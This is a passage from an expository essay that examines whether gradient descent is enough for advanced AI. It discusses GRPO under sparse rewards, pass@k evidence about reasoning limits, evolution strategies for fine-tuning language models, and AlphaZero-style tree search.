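If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny number to s to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the problem, even if a person might have learned from the failures. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) puts the chance that a group of eight attempts contains no success at 43 per cent if the model solves the problem on 10 per cent of attempts, and at 92 per cent if it solves it on 1 per cent. In the 20-step task with even odds at each step, only about one group in 131,000 would contain a success.

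GRPO also does little about credit assignment. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) points out that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless remark in a correct answer gets as much credit as the decisive step.

The method nevertheless works well enough to have changed the field. According to Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its paper on the DeepSeekMath model, to avoid training a second network to predict rewards. DeepSeek then used GRPO for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. According to Yue and colleagues, R1 was the first model with downloadable weights to match or surpass OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to use reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. DeepSeek also showed that this training could start directly from a pretrained model, without first training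 it on worked examples of reasoning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists R1 and o1 among the systems in which such training became central.

R1 is therefore evidence that a network can learn by gradient descent from a reward that is either 0 or 1. It's less clear what the network learned. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes R1's reasoning habits as arising spontaneously during reinforcement learning, but Yue and colleagues cite several studies that found the same habits, such as rechecking a step, in models that had only been pretrained.

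### Does this training add abilities?

The dispute depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first on 40 per cent of attempts and the second on 2 per cent. Its pass@1 is 21 per cent, but its pass@256 is over 99 per cent. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent and lowers the rate on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent, while pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

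Yue and colleagues found something like this in real models. They compared pretrained models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions trained on right-or-wrong rewards, using six sets of mathematics problems and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points on a set called Minerva. Tests on programming and on mathematics with pictures gave similar results, though they mostly used base models already trained to follow instructions.

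On 821 competition problems from Omni-MATH, 150 steps of GRPO raised the 7-billion-weight model's pass@1 from 10.2 to 25.1 per cent but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1 to 68.3. Another 300 steps raised pass@1 to 28.3 and lowered pass@256 to 63.9. The trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition, all of them among the 23 that its base model had solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model find solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

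Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has a 64 per cent chance of getting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge. A program is also very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Their stronger claim, that the base model already contained all the reasoning the trained model used, is less well supported. It rests partly on how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, which they measured on only two problems.

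They also tested distillation, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions from a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model at every k. Distillation also trains a network by gradient descent, so these results show that the network had little to learn from when its own attempts were the only source of solutions, not that gradient descent can't extend what a model can do.

Zhou attributes the lost problems to the model sharing its weights across all problems. A model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts usually gets no signal from it, but updates from easier problems still change its weights and make its answers less varied. The rare solution can disappear before it appears in any group of sampled attempts. Zhou tested a remedy that holds the model close to its original behaviour on any problem the base model fails eight times out of eight. On Omni-MATH, this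 gave a pass@1 of 29.0 per cent and a pass@256 of 73.0 per cent, both better than ordinary GRPO. Zhou's scores for the base model, and for one of three ordinary training runs, match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal, so the experiment is best treated as an account of the same result and not as an independent replication.

### A curriculum that moved the boundary

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training can move the boundary if the developer chooses the problems carefully. They first sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to measure its difficulty for the model. For problems the model had barely solved or just failed to solve, they trained it on a few solutions written by a stronger model. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran the whole cycle three times.

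The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. These averages cover five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the larger MATH500. The contrast was largest for Llama 3.1 on MATH500, where the base model's pass@256 was 73.6 per cent, compared with 55.4 after ordinary GRPO and 88.0 with the curriculum.

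This is hard to count as discovery because the teacher supplied solutions to exactly the problems from which GRPO could learn little or nothing, even though there were only 20 to 43 solutions per round for nearly 2,000 training problems. Some of the starting scores are also oddly low. Qwen3-8B solved 20.3 per cent of MATH500 on a single attempt, whereas *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.0 per cent for the base version of that model. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer in the required form. Each AIME set also has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

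Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three sets and beat the curriculum on two of them. The narrowing of the boundary that Yue and colleagues found is therefore common in small models but not universal.

### A few decisions the base model would not make

Zhang and colleagues looked inside the answers to see where the improvement came from. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, with GRPO, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then let the base model write the answers, but at every token they checked which token each model considered most likely. Where the two models disagreed, they used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions, or some 250 tokens in an average answer, and it recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain in pass@1. They also tried cheaper interventions:

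| How the answer was produced | pass@1 |
| --- | --- |
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at places set by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, but taking its own most likely token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, taking the trained model's token wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

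A single opening word recovered about a third of the gain, which suggests that training partly put the model into a style of working it already knew. The rest of the gain depended on which tokens were used and where. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, and adding "Wait" by rule made results worse, although the trained model used the word nearly six times per answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that favours the base model's more probable answers without any training. It gave no consistent gain on AIME, so exaggerating the base model's existing preferences was not enough.

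At k = 256, the base and trained models scored about the same, at 61.6 and 61.4 per cent, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. The mixture of the two scored 67.5 per cent. Its lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The mixture also requires running both models for every token. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@256 would suggest, not that training created reasoning the base model could never have produced.

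### What pass@k can and cannot show

A high pass@256 is useful to a system that can make many attempts and check them reliably. Without a checker, nobody knows which of the 256 answers is right. Sampling 256 answers from a frozen model and keeping one that passes is a crude form of outer search that uses no gradients. On Omni-MATH it solved 69.1 per cent of problems, compared with 25.1 per cent for a single answer from the GRPO-trained model. For a network that has to give one answer, with whatever reasoning it writes first, pass@1 is the relevant measure.

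Pass@k can't establish that an ability is new, because a language model gives every token some probability and so could in principle produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed if k were astronomically large. Failing 256 times also doesn't show that a problem is out of reach, since Cai and colleagues calculate that this is still compatible with a success rate of about 1.2 per cent. The results also depend on how tokens are sampled. Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so a solution that needed an excluded token could never appear.

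In the 20-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time has about one chance in 4,100 of succeeding within 256 attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time is almost certain to succeed. Training from 50% to 95% turns a task the model almost never completes into one it completes about a third of the time. One could still say that this training adds no new ability, because the first model could have made every choice that the second one makes.

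All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and fairly short training. Yue and colleagues leave open whether models given much more training would eventually beat the base model at large k, and Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did.

### When no attempt succeeds

Evolutionary search doesn't need gradients, but when every candidate scores zero, it can only guess, as it does on parity. In the 20-step task with even odds, guessing at random takes about 1,050,000 attempts on average. A search that never repeats a failed attempt takes about 524,000. No method can do better if a failure reveals only that one combination was wrong.

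Search does have an advantage once it finds a successful candidate, because it can store that candidate permanently. A gradient update only makes the successful attempt somewhat more likely, and according to Zhou, later updates may undo that increase. One stored success is enough to solve a single problem, but not for a general skill, which has to work on problems the search has never seen.

Either method needs more information to do much better than guessing, and partial credit is the most direct way to supply it. If the reward in the 20-step task is the share of steps that are right, its expected value is p, with a slope of p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the slope is 0.25, about 26,000 times that of the all-or-nothing reward. A search benefits just as much, because it could change one choice at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and finish within 21 evaluations.

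*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) applies this to programming tasks that a model had never solved in any of its sampled attempts. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped the model start learning but soon brought no further improvement. The researchers then switched to a reward for passing every test, and after a period of exploration the model suddenly found the key strategy. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), rewards for each correct step raised a model's success rate on a competition problem to over 90 per cent, where rewards for the final answer alone had not been enough. Some of its solutions differed from the reference solution. However, this method requires someone to know the correct steps in advance, so it can't be used on a problem whose correct steps are unknown.

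Partial credit can also leave a model good at only part of the task. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs in Q, a terse language used in finance, and rewarded it for each test passed, with a bonus for passing them all. After ordinary GRPO, 89.1 per cent of its programs were valid Q, but only 5.0 per cent solved the problem. They then put two worked examples into half of the prompts at the start of training and gradually reduced that share to zero. The model trained this way solved 26.3 per cent of the problems without seeing any examples, although slightly fewer of its programs were valid. With a different training algorithm, the technique made results worse on two of five puzzle tasks.

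A curriculum instead starts with problems on which the learner sometimes succeeds. A two-step version of the 20-step task has a slope of 0.25 at even odds, and because the steps share a weight, practice on the short version also makes the long one easier. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compares ways to start learning a task that a model always fails. The baseline methods it tests never succeeded, but mixing in easier problems worked. Cai and colleagues prove that a group is most likely to contain both successes and failures when the model succeeds half the time. A program that plays a board game against an equal copy of itself gets this balance automatically, since one side normally wins. In mathematics, someone has to find or write the easier problems, and they help only if the skill carries over to the harder ones.

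If the answer is known but the solution isn't, the answer can serve as a hint. Shi and colleagues gave a model the correct answer, had it reason toward that answer, and then trained it to produce similar reasoning without the hint. After ten hours of training, Qwen3-8B scored 82.9 per cent on chemistry questions, compared with 73.9 for GRPO and 41.5 before training. This method needs less outside help than training on a teacher's full solutions, but it still needs questions whose answers are already known.

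Exploration bonuses do not require a known answer. They reward the learner for trying something unfamiliar or keeping its choices varied, which gives it a gradient to follow even when the task gives no reward. That gradient favours novelty or variety, which may not lead to success. In a single run, Zhou rewarded a model for less predictable output, and its pass@256 on Omni-MATH rose from 68.4 to 70.8 per cent while its pass@1 fell from 25.0 to 22.9 per cent. A bonus for entering new rooms will eventually lead an agent to the exit of a maze, but a bonus for trying new combinations can at best halve the average number of attempts needed to open a combination lock.

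## Learning without gradients

Gradient-free search has no advantage over gradient descent on parity, or on tasks where every attempt scores zero. Premise 4, that such search doesn't share the limits of gradient learning, could still be true of ordinary training, where some attempts score higher than others. Researchers have tested this by training networks without backpropagation. Their results apply to the reading of "sufficient" in which a gradient-free method, such as evolution, finds the network's weights.

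### Noise in the weights

Most of this work uses evolution strategies. A program makes several copies of a network and adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy. It scores the copies on the task and moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly. It then discards the copies and repeats the process.

Suppose a network has two weights, 2 and 5, and its score is three times the first weight minus the second, so 1. The program doesn't know this formula and can only measure scores. It tries four copies:

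| Change to the first weight | Change to the second weight | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 1.2 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Copies with a higher first weight average 1.3 and those with a lower one average 0.7. A difference of 0.6 over a distance of 0.2 gives a slope of 3. The same calculation for the second weight gives −1. These are the exact slopes, and the program computed them without differentiating anything.

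In practice the noise is usually normally distributed. If θ is the original weights, R the score, ε standard normal noise and σ its scale, the average score of the copies is

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)].

Each copy's weights are x = θ + σε, and the logarithm of their probability density is −|x − θ|²/2σ² plus a constant. Its slope with respect to θ is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The score-function identity, applied to random weights instead of random actions, then gives

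∇J = (1/σ) E[R(θ + σε) ε].

This is the procedure described above, which multiplies each copy's noise by its score and takes the average. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the same derivation and point out that J is smooth even if R has jumps. They also prove that in very large networks the update approaches the ordinary gradient of R if the noise is small enough and R is smooth in some region around the current weights.

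An evolution strategy therefore follows a gradient without using backpropagation. It differs from the branching and pruning that Ok recommends because it keeps none of the copies and has only a single lineage.

### The cost of random directions

Backpropagation computes every slope in one pass, whereas an evolution strategy gets only one number from each copy it tests. If the score is linear in d weights, recovering all d slopes exactly takes d measurements in independent directions, plus one for the starting score.

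With random directions the estimate is never exact, but its error is easy to calculate. Split each copy's noise into a part along the true gradient and a part at right angles to it. After weighting by the scores, the first part has the same average for every copy, and this is the signal. The second part points in a random direction each time, so averaging over N copies shrinks it by a factor of √N. In the analysis by Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, the ratio of noise to signal comes to

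√((d − 1)/N).

Reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes about as many copies as the model has weights. A language model with 7 billion weights would need billions of copies for one step. Earlier researchers had used populations of thousands on far smaller networks.

### Thirty copies of a language model

Xin Qiu and colleagues nevertheless made the method work with 30 copies. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), they fine-tuned all the weights of seven language models, which ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Their main task was Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO with groups of 30. Evolution strategies usually matched the final performance of reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many training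 evaluations. They brought the smallest model to 14.4 per cent accuracy, whereas reinforcement learning left it at 0.3.

Qiu and colleagues suggest several reasons. Reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every token, so noise builds up over a long answer. An evolution strategy adds noise to each copy of the model once, and the copy then answers without further randomness. Averaging over nearby weights may also smooth a jagged reward, and large models may have relatively few directions that matter for a new task. They also speculate that evolution strategies could be necessary for superintelligence because they don't need human guidance on the intermediate steps. But GRPO can also learn from final answers alone, so that argument doesn't favor evolution strategies over it.

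Scoring whole networks is convenient when the goal depends on several separate runs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. They rewarded correct answers and accurate self-assessments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate, the self-knowledge of a model with 3 billion weights rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.94 they measured for GPT 5.2. They chose an evolution strategy because backpropagation can't compute gradients across independent runs. The score-function estimator doesn't need gradients across runs, though, because it could reward both answers for their joint result.

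Rare rewards remain a problem, as they are for GRPO. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training stalls when the population is too small for the reward, and that coarse rewards, such as right or wrong, need larger populations than finely graded rewards.

### Why so few were enough

With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the update moves the weights about 15,000 units in directions unrelated to the gradient for every unit of useful movement. *Hyper-ES* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect the direct method to be "ineffective and unstable" in large language models, and proposes searching a much smaller set of promising directions instead.

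Dailey and colleagues argue that most of the useless movement, or noise, is harmless because it is spread evenly over all 7 billion directions and lowers the score only in those where the score curves downwards. If only ten directions matter besides the gradient itself, the noise along those ten is typically √(10/30), or 0.58, times as long as the useful movement, and the rest of the noise doesn't affect the score. The population therefore has to be large compared with the number of directions that matter, not the number of weights. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the success of small populations to a small set of highly curved directions that dominates improvement.

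When Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per step grew with the number of noisy copies, then levelled off at about 30. For most of the training, every copy did worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. Noise of this size damages all the copies by a similar amount, but it does slightly less damage when it points partly in a direction that improves the score, so the weighted average moves the model in that direction. With smaller noise, some copies beat the original, but training was slower because tiny irregularities in the score obscured the differences between directions. Taking a small step towards the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than averaging them all.

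Dailey and colleagues call this a new paradigm, distinct from gradient descent. Their mathematics supports a more modest description, since only movement along the gradient of the reward counts as progress in it. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can improve without backpropagation, but it doesn't show that selecting the fittest candidates causes the improvement.

### What pretraining had already done

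All of these language models had been pretrained by gradient descent, which seems to be a large part of why the method works. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested a cruder method than an evolution strategy, with only one round of selection. They created up to 5,000 versions of a pretrained model by adding random noise, kept the 50 that scored best on the training problems, and chose each answer by a vote among them. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models with up to 8 billion weights.

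The comparison somewhat favors random guessing, because fifty models have to answer every question, while the PPO and GRPO models in the main comparison answered once. Gan and Isola also found that part of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. In a later replication, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), 300 random changes produced lasting improvements on school mathematics in 12 of 18 models. But on average, only a fifth of the 20 best-scoring versions still beat the original on new problems, so many of the apparent improvements were luck.

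Random guessing works much less well on small models and hardly at all on untrained ones. Across models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, Gan and Isola found that the share of random weight changes that helped rose steadily with size. They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next point on a curve. Before pretraining, no nearby set of weights could continue a straight line, but after pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, many could. They conclude that once a model has been well pretrained, it doesn't much matter which method is used to train it further. That counts equally against any special advantage for gradient-based reinforcement learning or for evolution.

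### Larger changes and more forgetting

Later comparisons with GRPO were less favourable to evolution strategies than the first. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. The gap was much larger for Llama 3.2 on Countdown, where GRPO scored 37.6 per cent and evolution strategies 15.2 per cent. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO software or its settings may explain why their results differ from those of Qiu and colleagues.

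Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer model with 4 billion weights and got results closer to the original ones:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 steps | Evolution strategy, 300 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
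| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

The two methods reached similar accuracy but changed the weights very differently. After the first task, the evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk, in which the squared distance is α²dT/N after T steps of size α. With a step size of 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, the formula predicts a distance of about 86.6, and they measured 87.3. Almost all the movement was therefore noise. Models partway between the two solutions performed about as well as either, so the extra distance did little harm on the trained tasks.

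The evolution strategy did more harm than GRPO to other abilities. After training on all four tasks in turn, its model had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent on a test of general knowledge, while GRPO's had risen to 78.3. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategy's model gained 2.2 points and GRPO's lost 1.3. The pattern was clearer in the work of Abdi and colleagues, where the evolution strategy's score on an older common-sense task fell by about 10 per cent from its best level while GRPO's stayed stable. The score kept falling after performance on Countdown had stopped improving. Evidently, drift that is harmless for one task can build up and damage performance on others.

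### Pretraining without backpropagation

Fine-tuning starts from a network that gradient descent has already trained, so it's a weak test of whether evolution could train one without it. Sarkar and colleagues tried pretraining a language model from scratch. They first had to make large populations practical. In a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 weights, ordinary noise takes nearly 17 million random numbers per copy. Their method, EGGROLL, multiplies a random column of 4,096 numbers by a random row of 4,096, so it needs only 8,192. Each copy's noise is simpler, but the average over many copies can still change the layer in any way.

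The model had six layers and predicted text one character at a time. Its weights and calculations used only 8-bit whole numbers, so a small enough change to a weight either has no effect or makes the output jump. This makes the network itself non-differentiable, which ought to suit a gradient-free method best. With a population of 1,048,576, the model's prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation with the same amount of text per step, had an error of 3.58.

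But the gradient-free model used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The transformer is also a different design, and its developers trained it with plain stochastic gradient descent rather than the more elaborate optimisers standard for language models. A population of two did far worse than the larger ones, so the small populations that suffice for fine-tuning are not enough for pretraining. The experiment shows that pretraining without backpropagation is possible on a small scale, but gives no reason to think it would be affordable for a frontier model. The gap could narrow where data is scarce and computation is plentiful.

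### The child and the hot pot

Ok's case for a different way of learning rests more on the example of a child touching a hot pot than on evolution strategies. In *Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (II)*, Ok describes the child's evidence as binary, because touching pots is safe until suddenly it isn't, with no slightly painful pot in between to provide a gradient. The child immediately concludes that pots on stoves may be dangerous. Ok infers from this that discrete observations require discrete updates.

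The inference doesn't follow, because a yes-or-no observation can still produce a smooth loss. Suppose the child's probability p that the pot is hot is the logistic function of a single weight w, and p starts at 1 per cent, so w is about −4.6. After the burn, the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to w is −(1 − p), or −0.99. One gradient step raises p to only 2.6 per cent with a step size of 1, but to 99.5 per cent with a step size of 10, so a single step can be as abrupt as the child's change of mind. The step is also larger when the event is more surprising, as Ok thinks it should be. If the child had already given the pot a 90 per cent chance of being hot, the slope would be only −0.1.

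Engineers avoid such large steps because a network's weights are shared, so a step big enough to fix one belief would also disturb many others, and one misleading observation could undo it. Ok is right that the child learns more selectively, forming a general rule about pots from one event while leaving most other beliefs alone, and a large step size doesn't explain this selectivity.

A language model can learn from its context without any change to its weights. If it has just read that a pot is hot, it will normally advise against touching it, because the new information is in the text it processes for every later word. Coding models do the same when they read an error message and try a different approach, as they did in *Zero2Repo*. Such revisions are immediate, respond to discrete events, and can be specific to one pot. Gradient descent produced this ability, so these are examples of gradient-trained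 networks learning while in use.

These revisions last only as long as the text does. Abdi and colleagues note that chatbots work around this by saving notes about a user and rereading them later, but that changing a deployed model's weights remains an unsolved problem. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence) makes a stronger objection. It argues that people constantly alter their knowledge while they think, and that what they learn in the first few seconds on a problem can be essential to the next few. Without such changes, a person would be like an amnesiac. It contrasts this with GPT-3, a 2020 language model whose weights were fixed when it answered. Today's models write long chains of thought and can build on what they wrote earlier, which meets part of the objection. This doesn't settle whether notes can replace lasting changes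 to the weights for the kind of mastery that takes a person years.

### Networks that stop learning

Networks whose weights keep changing can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually got worse at learning new ones, until they learned no better than a shallow network. This is different from forgetting, since a network could remember its old tasks perfectly and still be unable to learn another.

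Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new random weights to the small fraction of units that contribute least. They concluded that sustained learning needs a random, non-gradient component in addition to gradient descent. This is the best experimental support for Ok in this area. The new units resemble mutations, and replacing the least useful ones resembles selection. But backpropagation still trains the network, including the new units, so the result supports a small addition to gradient learning, not a replacement. It also doesn't apply to a model whose weights stay fixed after training.

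Learning without gradients has not yet been shown to solve the problems of continual learning, and the comparisons from 2026 don't settle the matter. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, GRPO remained fairly stable through four tasks, but four tasks are too few to reveal a loss that builds up slowly. That study and one by Abdi and colleagues mainly measured forgetting, and evolution strategies often forgot more than gradient-based methods.

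### What natural evolution proves

Natural evolution produced human beings without backpropagation, so gradient-free search can lead to general intelligence. This does not prove that such search can lead to superintelligence, because evolution has not produced anything that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

It is also unclear how much evolution contributed to human intelligence. *Against evolution as an analogy* distinguishes an outer search process, evolution, from the inner process it found, the brain's way of learning. People learn to answer hard questions within their own lifetimes rather than over generations of evolution, and nobody's genes contain chess openings or organic chemistry. Genes couldn't hold much of this knowledge anyway. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, while a brain has on the order of 100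 trillion connections.

The essay therefore compares the genome to an engineer's code for training a network, and a human lifetime to the training run. In this analogy, engineers play the role of evolution, and gradient descent corresponds to learning within a single brain. Evolution's success would then show that blind search can design a learner, but not which learning rule the learner should use. Whether brains use anything like a gradient is a separate question, but if they do, evolution itself produced gradient learning.

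According to the essay, people are also unlikely to build AGI by repeating evolution's search. Automated search works best for things that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as programs that label images. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, and a single trial can take weeks on a supercomputer. On this view, the billions of years that evolution took are a poor guide to how hard the problem is, partly because early humans had no culture full of ideas to learn from.

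The essay's discussion of GPT-3 weakens the contrast between evolution and gradient descent. It accepts that the trained model is a kind of learning algorithm and that an automated search found it, though it doubts that this kind is enough for AGI. That search was gradient descent, and no engineer programmed a language model to learn from its context. If evolution deserves credit for building something that learns, gradient descent therefore deserves some too.

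## Tree search around a network and search learned inside it

Gradient descent and evolution are alternative ways to find a network's weights. Search can also choose what to do once the weights are fixed. People can build this search around the network (outer search), or the network can learn to search internally (learned search), but only learned search could make the network sufficient on its own.

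### One round of tree search

The board game Go has several of Ok's four traits. Moves are discrete, players can't take back a bad one, and the only reward is a win or a loss at the end. In 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without using human games. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability for each legal move and a value, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down a tree of possible moves, always taking the move with the highest score

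Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N).

Q is the average value the search has found beyond that move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. U therefore directs the search towards moves with a high P and shrinks for each move as N grows. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates Q and N for every move on the path to it.

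Suppose there are three legal moves, with probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Suppose also that Q starts at 0 and U is exactly P/(1 + N). The first simulation tries A, which has the highest score.

| Simulation | Move tried | Value found | New score of A | New score of B | New score of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
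| 3 | B, then a reply | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | B, then another reply | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.1 |

Move A looked best at first, but the position after it was poor, so the search switched to B and began examining the opponent's replies. (The real program also multiplies U by a factor that grows with the number of simulations, so it would eventually try C.) The four visits give search probabilities of 0.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 0 for C. The program uses these probabilities to choose its move and saves them, along with the final result of the game, as training targets.

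The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's value, π is the search probability of each move and p is the network's own. The last term is a penalty on large weights. In the middle term, the slope for each move's score before the softmax is p − π, which comes to 0.35 for A, −0.45 for B and 0.1 for C. A gradient step therefore makes B more likely and the other two less likely. With better probabilities and values, the next search is stronger, and so are the targets it produces.

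The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, but the program never differentiates the rules. The search probabilities and the result are fixed numbers in the loss, like the rewards in REINFORCE. The search also makes credit assignment easier, because each move gets its own target instead of an equal share of the credit for the result.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This is strong evidence against premise 2, that gradient learning needs a differentiable world. It doesn't show that gradient descent could have reached this level without search, since search supplied the training targets.

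### Trading search for training

Silver and colleagues also trained a larger version for 40 days and measured its Elo rating with and without search. A 200-point lead in Elo means about a 75 per cent chance of winning. With five seconds of search per move, the program rated 5,185. When it played the network's most probable move without searching, it rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network alone was slightly weaker than the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015, and 684 points weaker than AlphaGo Lee. This Go network was strong by itself, but clearly superhuman only when combined with search.

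The network in turn lets the search examine far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero evaluated 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional engine it beat, evaluated 70 million. On Ok's measure of intelligence as compressed search, this would be an 875-fold saving if every evaluation took the same amount of computation, but a large network's evaluation takes much more than one of Stockfish's.

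More training can replace some of the search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On a 9×9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in search compute. At that rate, with 100 times as much training, an agent that needs a tree of 225 positions could play as well without a tree.

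Jones was surprised, having expected computation during play to be worth much less than computation during training. A possible explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. If so, whether to add training or search depends on how often the system will be used. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of computation and each answer takes 1. Ten times the training would take an extra 9,000 units and save about 0.93 per answer, so it would reduce total computation after roughly 9,600 answers. More training might therefore suit a company with a billion users, but a mathematician with one unsolved problem might prefer more search.

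Hex on a small board is a favorable case, because the best agents reached perfect play and could not improve further. All of them had also trained with search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only Jones for the rate at which training and search can replace each other.

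### Strong chess without a tree

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, moved all the search out of play and into the training data. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate 15 billion moves from 10 million human games, for 50 milliseconds each, and trained transformers to predict the evaluations. During play, the transformer scores every legal move and the program plays the highest-scoring one, without examining the opponent's replies.

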